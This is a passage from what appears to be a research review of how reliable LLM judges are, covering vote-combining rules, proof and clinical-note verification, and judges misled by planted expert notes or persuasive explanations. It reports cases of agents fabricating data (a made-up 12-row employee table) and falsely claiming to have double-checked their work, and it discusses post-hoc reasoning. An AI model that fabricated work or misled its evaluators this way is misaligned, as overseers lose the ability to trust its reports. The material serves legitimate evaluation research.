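Here ρ is the correlation between two passes over the same candidate. The table applies the model to both error rates, using an invented value of 0.5 for ρ.

| Rule | Flaws caught if independent | False alarms if independent | Flaws caught if ρ = 0.5 | False alarms if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass only | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of nine objects | 27% | under 0.01% | 39% | 4% |
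| At least two of nine object | 93% | 7% | 61% | 9% |
| Any of nine objects | 99% | 37% | 72% | 13% |

Rejecting on any objection raises d' from 1.39 to 2.66 when the passes are independent, but only to 1.71 when they are correlated. In the correlated case, using nine times the compute mostly makes the threshold stricter. The majority vote gives almost the same result as a single pass.

The correlation between real judges can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

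k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case, and the panel did no better than its best member. These were different models. Repeated passes by one model share all of its training, so they probably overlap at least as much.

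### Rejecting on a few objections

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, compared rules for combining the votes of 14 judges. The judges assessed comments that models had written to help school students fix 366 faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised that to 30.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

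If fourteen independent judges each caught a quarter of the bad comments, a majority vote would catch only about 4% of them, so these judges must have been catching largely the same ones. This overlap also limits how much a veto can help. Jain and colleagues used human labels to help choose four as the veto threshold, and a developer would need such labels too.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, took the rule to its limit and rejected a proof on a single objection. They tried three ways of dividing the work:

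- In the simple variant, the judge reads the whole proof several times in parallel.
- In the vertical variant, it reads the proof once, but in chunks of a few lines. Each call sees the full proof and has to look for errors only in its own chunk.
- In the progressive variant, it first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so obvious failures cost little.

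GPT-5-mini was tested on 1,000 human-graded proofs of olympiad problems, and only proofs with full marks counted as sound. The detection rate for the ordinary check is calculated from its balanced F1 score.

| Method | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 66% | 8% | 1.80 | 0.49 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 82% | 15% | 1.94 | 0.07 |

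The progressive method caught many more flaws, but most of the change came from a stricter threshold. Balanced F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.833. A judge with the original d' of 1.80 and a neutral threshold would score 0.816, so about three quarters of the gain could have come from strictness alone. The rise in d' may be within sampling error.

Huang and colleagues also raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort so that it wrote one longer chain. Balanced F1 improved more per token when they spent the tokens on simple or progressive checks instead. The comparison favours these pessimistic methods because the ordinary judge leaned towards approval, and rejecting on any objection automatically corrects that. It shows that a stricter rule for combining short checks can correct a lenient judge with fewer tokens than longer reasoning, but not that a longer chain is worse at finding faults.

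The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how much the twelve simple passes overlapped. On a 300-proof subset, one pass rejected 7.7% of sound proofs. If the passes had erred independently, twelve would have rejected 62% of them, but the balanced F1 of 0.87 that Huang and colleagues report is possible only if the rate was 23% or lower. The passes evidently repeated the same false alarms, which kept the rule usable. Twelve passes used about 36,000 tokens per proof, while the progressive method scored 0.85 with about 7,000, presumably because each new check covered a different part of the proof.

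Huang and colleagues found that adding more votes to a majority vote hardly changed the results, which agrees with what Pandit and colleagues found for votes over short, low-effort judgments. If every flaw had the same chance of being caught, adding votes should push detection towards 100% if that chance was above half, or towards zero if it was below. The flat results suggest that a judge catches some flaws nearly every time and misses others nearly every time.

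### False alarms that were real errors

The false-alarm rates above are accurate only if the human graders were right. Huang and colleagues went back and read the judges' objections to proofs that the graders had marked as sound but the progressive method had rejected.

| Judge | Critical error that graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
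| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Of GPT-5-mini's 20 apparent false alarms, half were correct rejections and only four were baseless. The others pointed to minor errors, and whether those justify rejection depends on the standard. With a capable judge, the strict rule therefore causes fewer wrong rejections than it appears to from the labels. But nearly all the apparent false alarms from Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the four judges, were real.

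This review can only improve the method's score, because the reviewers looked for mislabelled proofs only among those the method rejected. An ordinary check's apparent false alarms might contain just as many real errors, and reviewing those too would change the comparison less. The reviewers also designed the method, so they may have favoured it. But they published the cases, and favouritism alone would make the contrast between the strong judges and Qwen3-30B hard to explain.

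A test on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad does not use the labels. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 when it answered directly. When it revised its proofs until a judge accepted them, it scored 17 with twelve simple passes per check and 22 with the progressive method, which used a quarter fewer tokens. The test had only six problems, so this ranking of the methods is suggestive at best.

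### Checking each step separately

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that judges improve steadily as they generate more reasoning tokens. This is not strong evidence that longer deliberation helps, because the extra tokens come largely from calling the judge separately for each step of a solution, with the problem and the earlier steps as context. The judge writes a new chain of reasoning in each call, so the total number of tokens can grow without any single chain getting longer.

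The main test used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The judge has to find the first faulty step in each solution, if there is one. The solutions average about 7.6 steps, so checking each step separately takes about as much compute as judging the whole solution eight times and voting. The table gives F1 scores averaged over four sets of problems.

| Judge | One chain | Eight chains and a vote | One chain per step | Eight chains per step and a vote |
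|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

With similar amounts of computation, all four judges did better with separate checks than with votes. The gain did not depend on long reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model that writes only a short explanation, improved from 45.0 to 60.0 when it checked the steps one at a time. These results are good reasons to divide a judge's attention, but they provide little evidence on whether a judge that examines the whole solution in one chain should think for longer, because the experiment never lengthened that chain while keeping everything else the same.

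Voting helped here, unlike in the two studies of proofs, perhaps because the task was different. A judge that has to name the first faulty paragraph can be wrong in many ways, so the wrong votes are split among several answers and rarely outnumber the votes for the right one. When a judge can only accept or reject, all the wrong votes go to the same verdict.

Separate checks also bring back false alarms, since one objection is enough to reject the solution. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will reject about 14% of sound solutions with 7.6 steps, and 64% of those with 50 steps. On GSM8K, the easiest of the four sets, the larger DeepSeek judge's F1 fell from 83.9 to 80.3 when it checked each step once, but rose to 86.6 when it voted on each step. Stray objections could explain this pattern, although F1 alone can't confirm it. In another experiment, judges that checked steps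 separately rejected more correct answers than judges that assessed the whole solution, but the answers they accepted were very likely to be right.

### Faults that leave nothing to point at

A judge checking a proof step by step can read every step, but an omission gives it no text to examine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions in clinical notes that AI systems draft from recordings of medical consultations. The judge reads the transcript and the note, and has to notice if the note leaves out, for example, a patient's allergy.

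The researchers made a flawed twin of each note they had checked and repaired, either by removing one fact or by adding or altering something. They measured paired discrimination, the probability that the judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean twin, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across eight designs that asked for one overall judgment without extended reasoning, judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Asking eight times and averaging the scores helped only slightly.

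Fox and colleagues then tested whether the judges just needed more time. They kept the prompt the same but raised the token limit from 1,024 to 12,000 and the reasoning effort from none to high, using 131 notes with omissions that they had kept out of all earlier tuning.

| What the judge has to do | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Give the note one overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
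| The same, with a list of the transcript's facts supplied | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Follow a hand-written prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Follow an automatically optimised prompt that says to list the facts and check each | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Mark each listed fact as present or absent | 0.786 | – |

More reasoning helped the plain judge. The gain was 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15), and a medium budget, which reached 0.641, produced part of it. Only the budget changed, so this is a direct test of thinking time, and it gives no sign that longer reasoning led the judge to explain away omissions. But the gain closed only about half the gap to the method in the last row, in which one call lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note, and the judge then gives a separate verdict on each fact. With no reasoning, that method did better than the plain judge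 did with a great deal of reasoning, even when the plain judge had a similar list.

The benefit of a budget also depended on what the prompt told the judge to do. The optimised prompt gained the most, apparently because it called for a procedure that the judge could not complete in 1,024 tokens, while the hand-written prompt gained almost nothing.

These results suggest a cause of false approval other than rationalization. Judges without reasoning wrote no defence of the note before scoring it, yet they were still close to guessing about omissions. The same judges were good at spotting invented or altered content, so they weren't inclined to approve every note. The question "is anything missing?" seems to have given them nothing definite to check. In the drift model, an omission produces hardly any signs of a fault at each step, so the judge can weigh the evidence fairly and still approve.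 Asking "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives the judge something specific to look for. The two-step judge of web agents, which described a successful run before seeing the actual one, benefited in a similar way.

Fox and colleagues estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. A judge that had the list but gave one overall score used only four different scores for all 198 notes in the test. It may not have checked every item, or it may have identified a gap and treated it as unimportant. The second possibility leaves some room for excuses, although a good note can omit minor facts.

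The method starts by listing facts from the transcript, as the researchers did when they built their test, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But a cruder fact-checking recipe with its own prompts and lists scored 0.801. One of the researchers, a doctor, also reviewed ten notes on which the overall judge and a more elaborate version of the fact checker disagreed. Without knowing which judge had said what, the doctor sided with the fact checker on all ten.

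A list of what should be present doesn't cover what shouldn't be there, and on the full test set the elaborate version scored only 0.661 on added or altered content, compared with 0.939 for the best overall judge. Omissions also remained hard to find in practice, when the judge has no error-free version of the note for comparison. The optimised prompt with high reasoning caught 36.9% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. When another part of the note repeated the missing fact, none of the overall judges did better than chance, however long they reasoned.

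### Keeping the objections that matter

Checking many details produces many minor objections, so the newer methods put much of their effort into deciding which objections matter. Fox and colleagues' elaborate version grades each fact by its medical importance before checking any note. Rejecting notes that lack a critical fact catches 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, a d' of 1.24. Also rejecting notes that lack a supporting fact catches 59.0%, but raises false alarms to 35.7% and lowers d' to 0.59.

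Averaging does no better, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes record 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes record 92.9%. On the held-out notes, a cut-off on that percentage caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts and with the same false alarms.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) deals with small objections in two ways. A model first rewrites the proof in ordinary language as a set of self-contained blocks, each with its premises, argument and conclusion. The judge checks each block, assuming that the results that block relies on are correct. A further call, the calibrator, then reads all the objections and decides which are serious enough to count by a standard the user sets.

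In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow. The two statements were far apart in the original text, but the rewritten block put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the judge detected the mismatch. As with the clinical notes, the improvement came from giving the judge a definite comparison to make.

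On the proofs from Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the incorrect steps over eight runs, whether it used the blocks or read the solution as written. With the blocks, it flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Removing the calibrator made the results worse, and so did checking the steps one by one without rewriting them. Rewriting can introduce mistakes, so the method includes an optional comparison of the new version with the original.

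Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One ordinary reading found 54% of the errors, and further readings found almost nothing new, even when every objection was counted. One pass over the blocks found 66%, at about the same precision, and repeated passes raised this to 71%. The 12-point difference between the single passes is only about three errors. But the result for repeated ordinary readings is the strongest sign yet of how much passes over hard material can overlap in what they find.

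Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider a mathematician who has thousands of AI-written proofs to read, very few of them correct. Rejecting a correct proof would be a serious loss, so they set a limit on false alarms and try to catch as many flawed proofs as possible within it. Their method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from judging them. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller parts of it. A validator then classes each proposed error, one at a time, as unreal, minor or substantial. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any one of them passes a threshold.

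The next table compares OSVerify against 16 votes on the whole solution. It gives the share of flawed solutions each method rejected when false alarms could not exceed 5%. FirstProof-Eval contains research-level problems, and the other two sets contain competition problems.

| Test set | GPT-OSS-120B, votes | GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify | GPT-5-mini, votes | GPT-5-mini, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
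| Putnam100 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 83% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 36% | 58% | 43% | 60% |

Because the false-alarm limit is the same for both methods, a stricter threshold can't explain the difference. Extra computation can't explain it either, at least for GPT-OSS-120B on FirstProof-Eval, where OSVerify stayed ahead at every token budget Nie and colleagues compared. They chose both methods' thresholds using the sound solutions in the test sets, so a developer who has to set a threshold in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

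The gains from voting levelled off as Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes to 64. More votes give a better estimate of how often the judge would reject a solution, but they don't change that rate. If the judge rejects a subtly flawed proof no more often than an unusual but sound one, no number of votes will separate the two. A specific objection is easier to assess than a whole solution. GPT-OSS-120B's score for ranking flawed cases above sound ones rose from 0.68 for whole research-level solutions to 0.90 for individual objections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

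Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found a mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

The validator decides whether an apparent fault can be excused, so one might expect rationalization there. But the detection rate rose, and it would have fallen if the validator had excused too much. On Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues could not improve results by training GPT-OSS-120B as a validator. The untrained validator already rejected about as many flawed solutions as the proposer's objections allowed, so in most of the flawed solutions that still passed, the proposer had never found the real error.

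## Experiments that hand the judge a reason for its verdict

Rationalization should be easiest to see when a judge is given a conclusion to defend. Several experiments give the judge an earlier verdict or the candidate's own explanation, then examine whether the judge tests it or builds on it. This reasoning comes from outside the judge, so the results don't directly show how the judge's own thinking affects its verdict. A judge that trusts long explanations too much might still do better if it thought for longer itself.

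### A false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges. Each judged about 980 agent runs from five datasets covering file organisation, database editing, answering questions from the web, command-line work and fixing software bugs. The judges saw the full record of each run and could investigate it with tools, for example by running code or querying the database. The datasets' own automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

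Each judge assessed a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the run three more times, but was told in one added sentence that an expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that it had failed some requirements (or had met them all). This sentence always contradicted the judge's majority verdict, so it was false whenever that verdict had been right.

In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge counted the records, checked several and passed the run with 99% confidence. When given a note claiming the run had failed, the judge made the same checks and found the same 200 records, but wrote that it would defer to the expert and failed the run with 70% confidence.

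The table pools the five datasets, with the percentages calculated from the published counts. The last column gives the correlation between the number of steps a judge took and whether it wrongly reversed a correct verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correlation with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | +0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | +0.23 |
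| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | −0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | −0.27 |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes, but it was also the most easily swayed by them. Notes overturned 40% of its correct verdicts when each dataset is weighted equally, the study's headline figure. A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to only skimming the run, still overturned about 11% of correct verdicts across the four judges.

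All four judges, however, abandoned their first verdict more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and this held in 19 of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset. If they had simply deferred, the rates would have been equal. Either the judges were still taking the evidence into account, or they had been less sure of their wrong verdicts to begin with.

Some deference is also reasonable, because a confident expert is usually worth listening to. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that seeing earlier scores can help human raters when their individual ratings are noisy. But a judge that has just counted all 200 records has little reason to defer.

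### How the judges gave way

Brown and colleagues had three models compare each harmful reversal with the assessment the same judge gave without the note, then sort the reversal into one of three types.

In over-trust, the judge gathers the right evidence, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to match the note, as with the 200 records. This type made up 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. It also covers cases where the judge reinterprets a fact. For example, one agent described an instrument as a huqin, while the museum that held it called it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. The judge usually accepted this as close enough when there was no note, but when a note claimed failure, it found the same fact and called the identification incorrect. In the drift model, the note raised k.

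A judge hallucinates when it invents evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the run because it assumed the real check would look in a different folder.

In under-investigation, the judge stops investigating at the first sign that the note is right. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. When a note claimed that the work was complete, the judge noticed that the data looked like a sample but called this a minor concern. It never counted the real rows and rated the work 95% complete.

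Three people independently classified 97 of the harmful reversals without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The main result is sound, but the models' figures for hallucination are probably too high, because the models had applied that label almost three times as often in the same set.

Over-trust is not always rationalization. The judge that changed its mind about the erhu was building a case for the verdict, but a judge can also over-trust an expert without doing this, by openly setting aside its own evidence. Brown and colleagues count both as over-trust and don't give separate figures, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from rationalization.

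### Did longer investigations cause the reversals?

For the two Claude judges, harmful reversals became more common as the number of steps rose. Longer work may give a judge more time to rationalize the suggested verdict, but the number of steps was not assigned, so there are other possible explanations.

Runs that are hard to check need more steps and leave more room for doubt, so difficulty could explain both the long investigations and the reversals. The note could also cause the extra steps, as it did in the case of the 200 records, where the judge had finished its main checks but made three more to reconcile the result with the expert's claim. The correlations are also weak, accounting for only about 4–5% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped.

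The two open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) showed the opposite pattern, with fewer harmful reversals after longer investigations. This doesn't prove that extra work protected them either, because more of their failures were cases of under-investigation, and a judge that stops too early will often take few steps. Researchers would have to assign the number of steps at random to find out what longer work does. The number of steps also doesn't measure thinking time, since a judge can reason at length or hardly at all between two uses of a tool.

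### Towards the suggestion, not always towards approval

A false note can make a judge reject sound work if it claims failure, or approve flawed work if it claims success. Brown and colleagues measured both effects, counting only runs the judge had assessed correctly without a note.

| Type of task | Sound runs rejected after a note claiming failure | Flawed runs approved after a note claiming success |
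|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

The judges shifted towards the verdict suggested in the note, whether approval or rejection. On four of the five datasets, they were somewhat easier to talk into rejecting good work than into approving bad work. This may be because most work contains something to object to, which makes a claim of failure easy to support.

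The results on software bugs showed the opposite pattern. Brown and colleagues suggest that many of these runs included passing tests, which make it hard to persuade a judge that the work failed. They also suspect that some of the judges may have seen the benchmark in training. When this dataset is excluded, all four judges were more susceptible to claims of failure than to claims of success. For example, Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected 55% of sound runs and wrongly approved 24% of flawed ones.

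Brown and colleagues think judges may resist false notes better when correctness is easier to verify, but their results only partly fit this. GPT-OSS-120B lost 36% of its correct verdicts on software bugs, where tests can verify correctness, but only 6% on web research, where evidence is often hard to get.

### What a warning costs

The simplest defence was one line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. For Sonnet 4.6, this cut the share of correct verdicts that were overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that were corrected from 30% to 12%.

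Some of those lost corrections were worth having. Brown and colleagues classified the useful reversals of all four judges and found that about a third came from a better investigation. In one, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list, but the page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge accepted the claim as plausible and passed the run. When given a note that the run had failed, it looked for an archived copy, found that the film wasn't on the list and failed the run on that evidence. The other two-thirds came from reinterpreting evidence the judge already had or from deferring to a note that happened to be right.

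The warning's value depends on how reliable real notes are. Among verdicts that a note contradicted, the warning saved 13 of every 100 correct ones and prevented the correction of 18 of every 100 wrong ones. If those rates hold elsewhere, it does more harm than good when more than 42% (13/31) of the notes that contradict the judge are right. A competent human reviewer could easily be right more often than that. The warning was also written with this kind of note in mind, so it may work less well against others.

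Other defences did no better. When the judge had to cite evidence for every requirement, 16% of correct verdicts were still overturned. Passing on earlier findings as things to check is more promising. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a failed run contained. When told in a note that every type was present, it marked 46–65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When asked to verify them instead, it marked less than half as many, 22–24%.

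### Explanations that come with the answer

Judges receive explanations from whoever produced the answer more often than they receive notes from an expert. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. The judges saw an image, a question about it and an answer, with no reference solution. The images included medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. The answers came from GPT-5.4 mini, which had answered 84 of the questions correctly and 96 incorrectly. The researchers kept these answers fixed while adding or removing an explanation.

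A plain explanation of 80 to 100 words lowered the average detection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% and the false alarm rate from 23.3% to 12.6%. The criterion c rose by 0.39 on average, which means the judges became more lenient, while d' (sensitivity) showed no clear change. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

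The content of the explanations affected the judges' verdicts. An empty explanation, full of general phrases about careful analysis, made the judges very slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter and raised false alarms to 54%. The judges apparently detected when an explanation didn't support the answer, but they were much worse at detecting when it didn't match the image.

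The judges also found these questions difficult. Their average error rates without explanations imply a d' of only about 0.5, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Persuasive explanations did less harm when the judges could answer the questions themselves, but they still lowered detection from 84% to 77% on a separate set of easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time.

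Two judges moved the other way when given a plain explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. Gemini's threshold shifted by about the same small amount when the explanation was empty, so Gemini was probably reacting to the presence of text rather than to the argument. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but explanations made it more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

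### Weak and strong judges

A stronger judge might use the candidate's reasoning as evidence where a weaker one is misled by it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by showing judges either an answer alone or an answer with the full reasoning that led to it. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own. The table shows results for 500 factual questions, with all rates calculated from the published shares.

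| Who answered | Judge | Reasoning shown | Flawed rejected | Sound rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | no | 50% | 16% | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | yes | 14% | 4% | 0.65 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | no | 70% | 11% | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | yes | 71% | 17% | 1.51 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 71% | 9% | 1.88 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 92% | 44% | 1.59 | −0.64 |
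| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | no | 83% | 6% | 2.50 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | yes | 13% | 3% | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 88% | 8% | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 37% | 22% | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, became far more lenient. *SLMJury* described something similar when small judges followed a student's plausible steps, but those judges were also reasoning themselves. Claude became far stricter with Qwen3-8B's answers, and its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can find errors in the reasoning and use them. But 77% of those answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong, would raise accuracy anyway. Claude's d' did not rise, so the gain came from a stricter threshold.

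DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning was much more damaging. It made GPT-4o approve 87% of wrong answers, up from 17%, and both strong judges lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks convincing even when its answer is wrong.

The judges also reacted to how smoothly the reasoning read. In a further test, the researchers added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 49% to 18%. The prompt may have contributed to the drop, because it told judges to say "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Any distraction could make a judge less sure without convincing it that the answer was wrong.

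On easy mathematics problems, seeing the reasoning led the weak judge to approve nearly every answer, including 87% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 75% to 95%, because 94% of the answers were correct.

### When more detail makes judges suspicious

In the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues, the judges raised more false alarms when the accounts were more detailed, the opposite of what happened to most of the image judges. The restaurant judges still caught 99–100% of the bad recommendations, even when the account included a false claim to have double-checked the requirement that the restaurant failed.

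When the reviews were unlabelled, the judge complained in about 60% of false alarms that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews eliminated this complaint, but false alarms still rose with detail for three of the five judges. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, went from rejecting 25% of correct recommendations to 65%. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the judge treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it.

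Much of the difference probably comes from what the judges could check. Each bad restaurant broke one clear requirement, and the page always included a review that exposed the problem. The prompt also told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. An extra claim then can't hide the fault, but it gives the judge one more thing that it may fail to confirm. The image judges often couldn't read the answer reliably from the picture, and the judges of factual questions had only their memory to rely on, so the explanation filled a gap in their evidence.

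Claude Opus 4.7 took part in both the restaurant study and Brown and colleagues' experiment. An assistant's account of its own work swayed it only a little, but a note from a supposed expert led it to abandon more of its correct verdicts than any other judge did, even though it had tools to check them. It may discount claims from an interested party and trust those from a reviewer who seems independent. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that suggestibility is not a fixed property of a model.

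### A comparison with human readers

People can also miss errors in explanations, but the one small study that compares lengths does not show that longer explanations are steadily worse. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. Each answer was 42 to 150 words long and came with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-5. In seven of the answers, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted a wrong conclusion after it.

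| Length of the answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 28% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 20% |

People rejected correct and incorrect short answers about equally often, and did best with medium-length answers. However, the researchers sorted different answers by length instead of writing each answer at three lengths. This left an average of only two or three wrong answers in each group, so one unusually hard question could account for much of the pattern. Even the long answers were far shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

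Friedman and colleagues report that some participants noticed that the steps contradicted the conclusion, but that people generally went along with the conclusion. This resembles over-trust in AI judges, except that the reader could have found these errors without outside knowledge.

### When the judge does its own reasoning too

A judge that reasons before its verdict might check what it was told. There is little evidence on this, because most of these experiments did not vary the judge's own reasoning. The image judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available. When Cai and colleagues tried other formats, including one that made judges reason first, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 8 to 15 points out of 100, compared with about 14 in the main experiment.

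What a judge reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In a test of ten image judges, telling them to work out their own answer before looking at the candidate's raised their detection of wrong answers by 13% compared with showing them only the explanation. This instruction resembles Andrade and colleagues' two-step method. The benefit varied between models, and some may not have followed the instruction, since it did not force them to write anything down.

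*Faithful or Fabricated?* measured how much of the change in a judge's assessment was toward a label it had been shown. A score of 1 means that all of the change was toward the label, regardless of its size. With true labels, the ordinary procedure scored 1 for every model, and a chain-of-thought procedure scored between 0.91 and 1. With false labels, chain of thought almost eliminated the label's influence on some models, but Qwen2.5-7B still scored close to 1.

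Similarly, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which GPT-4 and Gemini estimated quantities after seeing a suggested number. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the number fully removed its influence. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect a judge from a suggestion, but none of these results shows that it makes the judge more suggestible. To test that, researchers would have to give the same judge the same false suggestion with low and high thinking budgets, and compare how often it accepted the suggestion.

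## What judges' written reasoning and internal activity show

A judge's reasoning might produce its verdict, or the judge might settle on a verdict first and then write reasoning to go with it. Error rates can't show which of these happened, so researchers have examined models' internal activity and judges' written reasoning. Only some of the research on internal activity tests judges, while much of it tests models that answer questions.

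### Probes and steering

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the model, such as the answer it will give. If a probe can predict the answer from activations recorded before the model has written any reasoning, those activations already contained information about the answer.

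*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used one of the simplest kinds of probe. It averaged the activations that came before "yes" answers and those that came before "no" answers, and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w. The usual measure of a probe's success is AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

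A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering tests this by changing the activations x while the model runs:

x′ = x + αw

α sets the strength of the push and whether it goes towards "yes" or "no". If the answer flips more often than after an equally large push in an unrelated direction, w affects the answer.

### Answers that a probe can predict before the reasoning

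The experiment used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them trained to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. Just before the reasoning began, the probe's AUC was above 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether an action is socially acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

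The researchers also took answers the models had got right and replaced the written reasoning with either dots or a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B. The replacement results are based on 50 answers per task.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by falsifying it |
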